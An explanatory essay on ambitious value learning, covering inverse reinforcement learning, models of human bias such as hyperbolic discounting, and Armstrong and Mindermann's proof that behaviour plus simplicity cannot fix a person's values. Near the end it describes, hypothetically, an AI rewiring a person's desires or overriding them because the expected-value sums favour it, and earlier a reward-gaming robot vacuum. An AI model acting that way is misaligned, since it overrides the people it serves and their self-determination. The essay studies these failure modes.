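# Could better models of human irrationality have rescued ambitious value learning? The debate of 2018 and 2019 and what followed

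## Learning what people want from what they do, up to 2016

Ambitious value learning is a proposal for making a very capable AI system safe. The system would observe how people behave, infer a utility function (a rule that scores whole futures by how much people want them), and act to bring about the futures with the highest scores. The utility function would have to be good enough that a system far more capable than any human could maximise it without disaster. AI safety researchers debated the proposal most intensively in 2018 and 2019. They focused on the problem that people make mistakes, many of them systematic, so what someone does is an unreliable guide to what they want. Inferring what people want from their behaviour therefore requires an account of those mistakes.

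The proposal grew out of the difficulty of writing objectives by hand. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) argues that even small errors in a hand-written objective can have bad results. It adds that machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis in a vast space, so perhaps data about human behaviour could pick out the right objective. Shah wrote the essay for a sequence on value learning on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The sequence also reprinted older essays by other people.

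### Inferring a reward function

The technical starting point was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states or outcomes by how desirable they are for the agent, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. An IRL algorithm is instead given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

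A woman goes out for lunch every working day. There is a doughnut shop on her route and a salad bar one block beyond it. Her *policy* is the complete rule for what she does in every situation, including where she would eat in the rain, with a colleague, or if the salad bar were shut. Her *reward function* scores the meals by how much she wants them. She may want a salad more and still stop for a doughnut, so her reward function alone does not determine her policy. Later authors call the map from a reward function to a policy the *planner*, and it includes all of her rationality, biases and limits. Two people with the same reward function can have different planners and so eat in different places. An observer sees only part of the policy and cannot infer the reward function from it without assuming something about the planner.

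Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour they analysed was optimal for the unknown reward function. Even so, they found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For instance, a reward function that gives every meal the same score makes every policy for choosing meals optimal. To choose among reward functions, they added heuristics that favour those under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. That preference is reasonable, but the researchers chose it themselves rather than deriving it from the data.

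Real people do not have perfect planners. Suppose the woman eats salad on nine days out of ten and a doughnut on the tenth, in identical circumstances. No reward function that ranks salad strictly above the doughnut makes all ten choices optimal. The usual fix is to assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. With α = 1, odds of nine to one in favour of salad correspond to a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Under this assumption, occasional lapses do little to mislead an observer who sees enough lunches, because the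 option she chooses most often must be the one she values most.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Russell, still describes IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human, and calls this a big limitation when the person is still learning the task. The paper studies one kind of learner whose regret (the value lost by not following the best policy) becomes negligible on average over time, and another that converges on an optimal Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some inference algorithms and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Both kinds of learner perform close to their best in the long run, so the analysis doesn't cover systematic errors that persist despite practice.

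For some purposes, learning the wrong reward function doesn't matter much. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) described an algorithm that uses IRL to learn from an expert. The algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it arrives at a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward function. A system that only has to drive as well as a good driver can have the wrong reward function, as long as it ends up driving the same way. The wrong reward function becomes a problem when the system should do better than the person it learned from.

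### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noticed that people who talked about an AI that "learns what I want" had two different projects in mind. His essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, described them as the ends of a spectrum.

At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, the system could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months and years it might adopt subgoals radically unlike the person's own. At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals someone is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing one bug without introducing others. It may correct errors, but only those the person would recognise as errors.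 A narrow lunch assistant would remind the woman that the salad bar closes early today. An ambitious one would work out how to weigh health against pleasure over her whole life, and act on the answer even if she had never reached one herself.

Christiano thought the ambitious project very hard. It requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. It also requires answers to unfamiliar questions, such as how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of them (population ethics), which kinds of creature matter, and what to do with unforeseen technologies. In many of these cases he doubted that there is any unified "what I want" to find. The narrow project seemed more tractable to him, and he argued that it could achieve more than it first appears to. A system could learn robust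 instrumental goals, such as keeping its user in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, and pursue those ingeniously without first settling the deeper questions. It could help a person deliberate by catching mistakes that work against the person's immediate purposes, and the outcome of long deliberation could then define what the person values. People with good assistants might also manage very sophisticated plans of their own.

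He did not think this settled the matter. A sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans do, and people will eventually want to use them. That takes a system well beyond correcting errors that its user can spot. Even someone who would rather avoid the ambitious version therefore has a reason to want it.

Shah defines the ambitious version more tightly. The system must explicitly contain a utility function and maximise it, and the result should exceed human performance, making the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. He also assumes unlimited computing power and data, so an experimenter can place a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and see what they do. These assumptions remove some practical worries, such as a system acting on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has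 converged. They leave open whether the utility function can be inferred from human behaviour at all.

One reader objected that somebody with different memories becomes a different person with different values, so the simulations would measure the wrong thing. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today and adding the simulated experiences to their real memories. But he accepted that anyone who finds the objection convincing has a very good reason to think that no method will find a true human utility function.

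### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Christiano posed a stripped-down version of the question in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* in 2015, about half a year before the Arbital essay. The problem is "easy" because he assumes away nearly everything that makes inference difficult in practice. Computing power is unlimited, and the observer has the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He made these assumptions because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well and match the performance of experts, and he wanted to know what else controlling AI would require.

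Suppose an observer has the full table for the woman on her way to lunch, listing the lunch she would choose after any course of events. The table predicts her choices perfectly, so no further observation could improve it. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better model, but a system that acts on this table will only copy her, including when she chooses doughnuts.

To serve her better than she serves herself, the system has to depart from some of the table's entries. Some entries reflect what she wants and others reflect a temptation or a miscalculation, but the table does not show which are which. An error model identifies the behaviour the system should discard as mistaken, and therefore also the behaviour it should keep. All of the improvement over imitation comes from the error model, which is why Christiano wrote that "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's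 the main affair."

Training usually rewards accurate prediction, which is not enough to supply an error model. The woman may want salad and give in to doughnuts, or she may want doughnuts and enjoy setting out with good intentions. If each explanation is paired with a suitable planner, both match every entry in the same table, so predictive accuracy cannot distinguish them.

Christiano was no more hopeful about writing an error model by hand. The models in use in 2015 were very simple. They either added random noise to the observations of the expert or assumed that the expert tended to choose better actions, with some randomness. He thought people were nothing like rational agents with noise added. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and a principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like "reproductive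 success", which nobody hoped to learn. He expected describing how people fall short of their goals to be at least as hard as describing human behaviour completely. Cognitive science might help one day, but he thought cognitive scientists were more likely to conclude that the question was not well defined.

Some parts of the argument are stronger than others. Two of its claims are close to true by definition: a copy of a person cannot choose better than the person, and any improvement needs some statement of what counts as error. Christiano also thought that no adequate statement was within reach, but he presented this as a judgement, and a proof covering part of it came only in 2017.

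To get around this, he favoured letting people correct their own errors, by giving them time, advisers and information and treating their considered verdict as the standard. When a reader suggested a related scheme to Shah, Shah replied that it contains its own error model: people may be mistaken in anything they do, except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most error models but might still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some of them might have done better by letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The deliberative approach therefore still needs an assumption about when people are mistaken, though a more plausible one.

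Christiano conceded that in narrow enough domains people behave almost rationally, a simple error model is roughly right, and goal inference works. He gave driving from one place to another as an example and added that, up to then, this had been good enough. He did not expect it to work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where decisions have consequences beyond any simple domain. He thought someone might still build a solution to the larger problem out of IRL in small domains, but that doing so would take new ideas.

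### Building known biases into the model

Psychologists and economists had been cataloguing systematic human errors for decades, and their work suggested a more hopeful answer. If those errors follow known patterns, a researcher can write the patterns into the planner and then infer the reward function as before. Owain Evans at Oxford tried this with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford. In the Arbital essay, Christiano thanks Evans and Stuhlmüller for discussions. Evans later explained that IRL interested him because others, especially Russell, had proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

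*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Noisy rationality handles this person badly because it treats mistakes as random errors, which cancel out over many observations. A craving biases the smoker's choices in the same direction every day, so more data only makes the observer surer that the smoker values smoking, and a model can predict every cigarette while still missing what the smoker cares about. In the slides for their conference talk, Evans and colleagues set out a three-step plan: build flexible models that cover a range of biases and cognitive limits, infer the biases and preferences together from behaviour, and, if that works, help people overcome the biases.

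Their paper covers two departures from rationality. The first is false belief. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible states of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in, but it can still be wrong and, for example, walk to a restaurant that has closed. The second is time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. They modeled this with *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard psychological model in which the value of a reward at delay d is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Value drops fast at first and then more slowly. With k = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. If both sums are delayed by another 30 days, the preference reverses, because $110 after 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 after 30 days about $3.23. On day 30,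 the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

Discounting alone does not fix what the agent will do, because a planner also has to predict its own later choices. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of action a in state s, seen from delay d, as

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, d + 1, a′),

where U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. A *naive* agent predicts a′ as if its future self would see things from the same distance as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ with the delay set to zero, which is how things will really look when the moment arrives. Both then choose with Boltzmann noise. The rule that turns utilities into choices does the job of the planner, with the biases written into it explicitly.

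The two agents take different walks through the same small grid of streets. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but it runs past a doughnut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to where she started, so her walk fits neither an efficient trip for a doughnut nor a trip to the café. Beth, who is sophisticated, has the same preferences as Alice but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it.

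### The doughnut and the salad in numbers

A calculation with the woman at lunch shows what knowledge of the bias adds. In this example, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a salad 10. The salad takes her one step longer to reach than the doughnut, and she divides each food's value by one plus its delay in steps. She is naive, so at each point she heads for whichever food looks better from there.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut, discounted | Salad, discounted | She heads for |
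|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 | salad |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | salad |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | salad |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 | doughnut |

A person might plan to eat a salad for lunch every day but eat a doughnut instead. An observer who sees only what she eats, and assumes she is noisily rational, would wrongly conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Watching her for a month would make the observer more confident without correcting the mistake.

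A second observer also sees her set out for the salad bar and knows how she discounts. Let the doughnut's value be D and the salad's value be S. She favoured the salad when she was three steps from the shop, so S/5 is greater than D/4, and S is more than 1.25 times D. She chose the doughnut at the shop, so D is greater than S/2, and S is less than twice D. The salad is therefore worth between 1.25 and 2 times the doughnut, a range that includes the true ratio of 10/6, or about 1.67. If the observer sees that she was still heading for the salad one step before the shop, the lower limit rises to 1.5. Most of this information comes from her change of course, which the first observer never saw or would have put down to noise.

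The second observer's inference depends heavily on knowing the discounting rule. If they had assumed that she discounts half as steeply, dividing by one plus half the delay, the same walk would have given a range of 1.2 to 1.5, which excludes the true value. The observer also assumes that the undiscounted values, 10 and 6, are what she really wants, and that her change of mind at the shop door is the mistake.

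### The inference and the human judges

In practice an observer does not know the discounting rule in advance, so Evans and colleagues inferred it along with the agent's other properties. They described an agent by five quantities: its beliefs about the world, its utilities, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate k and its noise level α. For each combination on a grid of values, a program computes how probable the observed walk would be for such an agent. Bayes' rule combines this with a prior, uniform over a bounded range for each quantity, to give a probability for every combination. They wrote the agents as short programs in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, so adding another bias means changing a few lines but not the inference procedure.

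If Alice's beliefs are accurate, the model infers from her walk alone that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked on. As in the lunch calculation, the behavior sets both a lower and an upper limit on the utility. Beth's detour is more ambiguous if a noodle shop on her route has closed and she may not know it, because she could have been avoiding temptation or going for noodles. The model gives each explanation a probability. It also links the café's utility to the discount rate, because someone who valued the café very highly and discounted only mildly could have walked past the doughnuts.

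The true preferences behind a walk on a grid can't be checked directly, so the paper compares its model with human judges, assuming that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the café, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for Alice, and to avoiding it for Beth. They gave lower ratings to explanations based on wanting variety or simply liking doughnuts or long walks.

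The second experiment withheld the earlier episodes, and the judges could not assume that the agent knew which shops were open. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's walk and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. One wrote of Alice's lapse that "The temptation was too much to fight". For each walk, the model and the people had the same top three explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency ranked lower in the model because even a naive or sophisticated agent produces these walks only if its utilities fall in a narrow range.

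The third experiment bears most directly on value learning. Fifty people watched one agent make three trips. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one reached the café by a detour like Beth's. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The paper's model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and a higher one if the prior makes heavy noise less likely. Of the fifty people, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café.

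The paper counts this as a majority on the model's side, but it reports a margin of error of seven points either way on the 54 per cent, so an even split also fits the data. A safer conclusion is that people do not simply equate what someone chooses most with what that person values most, because anyone who did would have picked the doughnut shop, and about half the judges did not. The paper also acknowledges that agreement with human judges shows that the model reproduces everyday psychology, which is evidence about real preferences only so far as everyday psychology is right about them. It names a better standard of evaluation and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

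The list of biases was easy to extend within the same framework. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a companion paper from the same autumn, added agents that plan approximately, by running random simulations of what might happen, and agents that are greedy or short-sighted in their planning, according to *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a Future of Life Institute page on research it funded. Here too, a researcher had first picked each pattern out of the psychological literature and decided that it was an error and not a taste. Christiano had said nobody knew how to learn that decision from data.

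## The proof that behaviour and simplicity do not fix a person's values, 2017 to 2018

In principle, a learning algorithm could do without a hand-picked list of biases by searching through every possible combination of planner and reward function, keeping those that reproduce a person's behaviour, and choosing the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann of the Vector Institute in Toronto argued that this search would fail. They proved that behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward function. They also argued, partly by proof and partly by conjecture, that preferring simplicity does not solve this problem. They published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2018. Shah reprinted a shorter essay by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned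 any values whatsoever*, in his value learning sequence.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The person in the paper's model lives in a world with states, actions, and known rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. Each action in each state earns a reward between −1 and 1. A state can include the whole history, so the model covers people whose choices depend on their past. For a planner p and a reward function R, p(R) is the policy that a person with both would follow. Armstrong and Mindermann call the pair (p, R) *compatible* with a policy π when p(R) = π, and every compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy. Like Christiano, they assume the observer knows the complete policy.

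Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. A woman with this planner walks into the doughnut shop whether she loves doughnuts, hates them or has no feelings about food. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. Observing the policy therefore rules out planners that never produce it, but does not rule out any reward function.

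A small example shows how little the observation contributes. Suppose the woman chooses once between a salad and a doughnut, and each can be worth −1, 0 or 1 to her. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 reward functions, of which three favour the doughnut, three favour the salad and three score them equally. A planner assigns one of the two foods to each reward function, so there are 2⁹ = 512 planners. She takes the doughnut. For any reward function, even the one that gives 1 to the salad and −1 to the doughnut, a planner fits her choice if it assigns the doughnut to that function. It can assign either food to each of the other eight, so 2⁸ = 256 planners fit. An observer who initially thought every combination of planner and reward function equally likely gave each reward function a probability of 1/9 before she chose, and still gives it 1/9 afterwards.

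Her choice becomes informative only when the observer restricts the set of planners. Eight of the 512 planners never choose the lower-scoring food and differ only in how they break the three ties. Another eight never choose the higher-scoring food.

| Planners the observer allows | She prefers the doughnut | She is indifferent | She prefers the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
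| The 8 that never choose the worse food | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The 8 that never choose the better food | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same doughnut, depending on what they already assume. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. To calculate how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners, which requires a probability for each planner.

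Armstrong's essay illustrates the point with a machine that has two buttons to press. It presses the first repeatedly and switches to the second whenever an outsider presses a third. That is the machine's complete algorithm, yet it is compatible with three accounts of what the machine wants. It might want to press the first button, in which case the outsider's intervention is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the intervention frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the intervention might change which button it enjoys pressing. One reader replied that a biologist could find out whether the intervention harmed the creature's evolutionary fitness. That would show which account is right only if we assume that creatures want whatever makes them fit, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject for people.

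### Why more observation does not help

Researchers in IRL had known since Ng and Russell that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh sorted these ambiguities into two kinds. The first kind concerns only the units of reward and is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding five to each changes no preference. The second kind arises because the observer has seen too few situations. If the woman is perfectly rational and always takes the salad from next door, nobody can tell whether she would walk ten blocks for it. An experimenter can find out by moving the salad bar, and Amin and Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour in a rich enough set of environments resolves this second kind of ambiguity.

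When a person's planner is unknown, observing her in new environments does not necessarily remove the resulting ambiguity about her values. Watching her in another town, for example, adds entries to her policy, but Theorem 1 still applies to the longer policy.

The older ambiguities also persist. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a parallel literature in economics. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward, yet in both, many reward functions can rationalise the same choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. Knowing the bias is not always enough, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential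 Discounting*. For agents who discount hyperbolically, like the woman at lunch, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. These results all take the planner's general form as given. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumption is missing, so the results describe the ambiguity that is left once someone has made it.

### How much an unknown reward function can cost

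Ignorance of the reward function would matter less if an AI system could find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. To show that there is none, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied AI systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could expect. The regret of π is

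Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Let M be the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. The theorem states that for every policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least M/2.

Pairing each reward function with its negative shows why. The policy that does best under −R does worst under R, so for any policy π, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R. For the reward function with the widest gap, the sum is M, so at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more. In the lunch example, the widest gap is 2, between a food worth 1 and a food worth −1. An assistant that always orders the same food for the woman risks losing the full 2, while one that tosses a coin expects to lose 1 whichever food she prefers. No policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

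This is a worst-case result. It covers every reward function, including bizarre ones, and doesn't imply that a typical system would do badly for a typical person. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that existing IRL methods come close enough to the desired performance, even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward function. There is good evidence for that in narrow tasks. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned drivers' and other travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL performs well on many well-specified problems, but they are concerned with systems meant to outdo people at tasks where people err systematically.

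Another reviewer thought the theorem added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, because an unknown planner distorts the evidence about rewards in the same way as an unknown corruption of the signal. The reviewer advised emphasising the paper's other result, about simplicity, as the novel and important part.

### The simplest explanations of a policy

Results like these are called No Free Lunch theorems, which say that no method of inference works well if every hypothesis is equally likely. The usual solution is to treat simpler hypotheses as more probable. For example, infinitely many formulas produce the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, but nearly everyone expects 10 next because the simplest formula gives 10. An observer could likewise treat simpler planners and reward functions as more probable.

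Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then construct three decompositions that are simple but useless. All three use the woman's policy, the full table of her choices.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the table, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all, since every outcome scores the same |
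| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the table lists, 0 otherwise | Have her act exactly as she already does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the table lists, 0 otherwise | Keep her from ever acting as she does now |

Each of these *degenerate* pairs reproduces her policy perfectly. In the first, she wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the second, she wants only to do what she does, so she never makes a mistake. In the third, she always does the opposite of what she wants.

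They are also about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. A program can recover her policy from any compatible pair, including the shortest, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code, the same for every person, then turn that policy into any row of the table. A degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most the length of this conversion code.

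The length of the code depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these conversions, and one more that reverses signs, never add more than c bits to the complexity of a pair. Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof rests mostly on this definition, so the proposition is only as strong as the claim that ordinary languages have a small c. That claim is plausible because choosing the action with the highest reward takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value in most programming languages.

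A critic could object that the correct account of the woman's values and biases is the simplest of all in a language where the single character "0" stands for it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. The objection doesn't help an observer much, though, because whoever designs such a language must already know the correct account, and so builds an assumption about her values into it.

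### The reward function with its sign reversed

Proposition 8 concerns the sensible decomposition, the one people would recognise as a fair account of what she wants and where she makes mistakes. For any planner p, the planner −p does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. If p with R yields her policy, then −p with −R yields it too, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding the minus signs takes very little code, so in a c-reasonable language the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits. Any difference comes from how the language handles signs, not from anything about her.

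Cancelling minus signs matter here because an ambitious value learner uses only part of its theory of a person. It discards the planner, because the planner contains her mistakes, and maximises the reward function that is left. If it has picked the reversed pair, it works to bring about what she least wants, even though it predicted all her choices correctly. In most theories, cancelling minus signs are harmless. A physicist who wrote every force as the negative of its negative would make the same predictions as everyone else.

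The same difference explains why the argument does not also show that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. Any history of the universe also splits into two parts, the initial conditions and the laws. Blank initial conditions, with a "law" that lists every event in order, would reproduce the history and need not be much longer than the shortest explanation. But a list of actual events does not specify what would happen in an experiment that nobody has run, and physicists can run it. The woman's policy already specifies her response to every possible situation, so no experiment could distinguish between two decompositions of it.

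### Running time and other measures of simplicity

An obvious repair is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The pair that rewards obedience to the table looks wasteful, since its planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs her whole policy again. Choosing among fifty actions means running the policy fifty times. An appendix to the paper therefore considers two measures, one that adds running time to program length and one that adds the logarithm of running time instead.

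Neither measure removes the problem. The pair with the empty reward function is unaffected, because its planner does not use the reward and runs as fast as the policy itself. For the other two degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a trick that works if the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner checks whether the code has the form "1 for doing what this policy does" and, if so, extracts the policy and runs it once. This needs slightly more code and saves nearly all of the wasted time.

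Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because the empty reward function is as simple as possible. Limiting the planner alone fails because a planner that takes the highest immediate reward is nearly as simple. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a program could then divide the situations in two, with a planner that blindly follows the table in one half and a reward function that copies the table in the other. The paper does not prove that such a hybrid is simpler than the sensible pair. It says only that there is no reason to expect the sensible pair to be simpler, a weaker claim than Proposition 7.

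Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and engineers instead use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In a note to Armstrong's essay, Shah says the proof does not clearly apply to every form of regularisation, though he finds it suggestive. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that some other technique might succeed where Kolmogorov complexity fails, but someone would then have to explain what makes that technique special.

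### The part that is a conjecture

Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule out that the sensible decomposition is the simplest. Proposition 7 would still be true in that case, because it only requires the degenerate pairs to come within c bits of the minimum. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were each 20 bits longer, each degenerate pair would be about a million times less likely than the sensible one, and Occam's razor would be enough to reject them. The reversed pair might remain a problem, but the general argument against simplicity would be much weaker.

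The paper therefore needs a further claim, Conjecture 9, that in a reasonable language the complexity of a sensible decomposition is not close to the minimum for a human policy. Armstrong and Mindermann support this with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative. A formal proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the problem.

One argument is that a full account of human error has to contain a great deal of detail. In an experiment on *anchoring*, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full decomposition has to specify the size of this bias for each person and each product, rather than just name it, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do the same for every other bias in every situation. From that decomposition, one could calculate how much value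 the person loses through error in any state. The decompositions with an empty reward function or a reward for obedience imply that she never loses any.

This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, since it also includes every effect of anchoring on every purchase. The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain much information that a short program could not extract from the policy. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine them. They add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into values, though they call this failure indicative, not proof.

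The argument from variation seems the strongest of these, because it directly concerns the missing information. The long failure is weaker evidence, because researchers have also failed to write a short program that generates human behaviour, and nobody takes that to show that none exists. A short program that computed sensible values from a policy would refute the conjecture, but nobody has found one or shown that none can exist.

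The reviewer who had asked for more emphasis on simplicity also criticised this gap most strongly. According to the report that NIPS published, the draft under review stated the claim as a formal theorem. It assumed that a program generating both the policy and a certain function of the sensible pair must be more than 5C longer than a program for the policy alone, where C is a constant. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, and thought the factor of five looked contrived to make the proof work. The size of C was also a problem, because the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones could grow exponentially with C, so being "among the simplest" might mean little without an upper limit on C. After the authors responded, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. The later text calls the claim a conjecture,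 which is a fairer description.

### Requiring a competent person with simple wants

Readers of Armstrong's essay suggested more direct restrictions on the decompositions. One proposed that the planner should achieve the reward function much better than chance, and that the reward function should be simple. These conditions exclude all three degenerate pairs. A person with an empty reward function has nothing to achieve, a reward for following the whole table is as complicated as the table, and so is its negative. The reversal of a sensible pair also fails, because it describes a person who is terrible at getting what they want. The reader soon noticed that the conditions also favour simple things that people bring about on the way to other goals. For example, "maximise entropy" is a very short reward function, and almost everything a person does increases entropy, roughly the disorder of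 the physical world.

Shah agreed that more assumptions give better results, but asked how anyone would know that the assumptions were correct and that there were enough of them. One example he gave was the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Suppose that, through effects nobody yet understands, human actions are making a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. An AI that makes this assumption would have to infer that people want the dystopia.

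Armstrong answered that the listed examples are easy to exclude, because ruling out one specific reward function takes at most one bit of information. But a vast number of other reward functions are simpler than the real one, and excluding them all takes so much information that the researcher ends up writing the real one by hand. Another reader objected that a single test can exclude a large class of bad reward functions, and thought a few obvious constraints might be enough in practice. Armstrong wanted to see those constraints written out first.

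The same reader suspected that the result would lower an AI's confidence in the right reward function only a little. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why a little doubt can still lead to a bad outcome. An AI might have to choose between leaving a person alone and rewiring their desires. It is 99 per cent sure that the person's original wants are the ones that count, and gives a 1 per cent chance that the new ones count instead. With invented numbers, leaving the person alone is worth 10 on either view, while rewiring them to crave something very easy to supply is worth 5 by their original wants and 1,000 by the new ones. The expected value of rewiring is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the AI rewires them.

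Armstrong and Mindermann also show in the appendix that if the person is less than fully rational, even an AI that knows their reward function with certainty gains by overriding them, for example by turning them into a perfect maximiser of that same function. They note that their formalism does not include mental integrity or self-determination, the grounds on which most people would object.

Assuming a competent agent with simple wants also has a more formal history. Laurent Orseau and colleagues used it in 2018 to judge whether a system is an agent with goals or just a device, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) recounts. They gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumed a planner that usually takes the best action and occasionally a random one. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, developed a version that does not fix the planner in advance. It weights each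 utility function U by

2^(−K(U)) / P(U),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, and P(U) is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well by U as the person does. A utility function scores highly if it is short and the person achieves it to a degree that few random policies would match.

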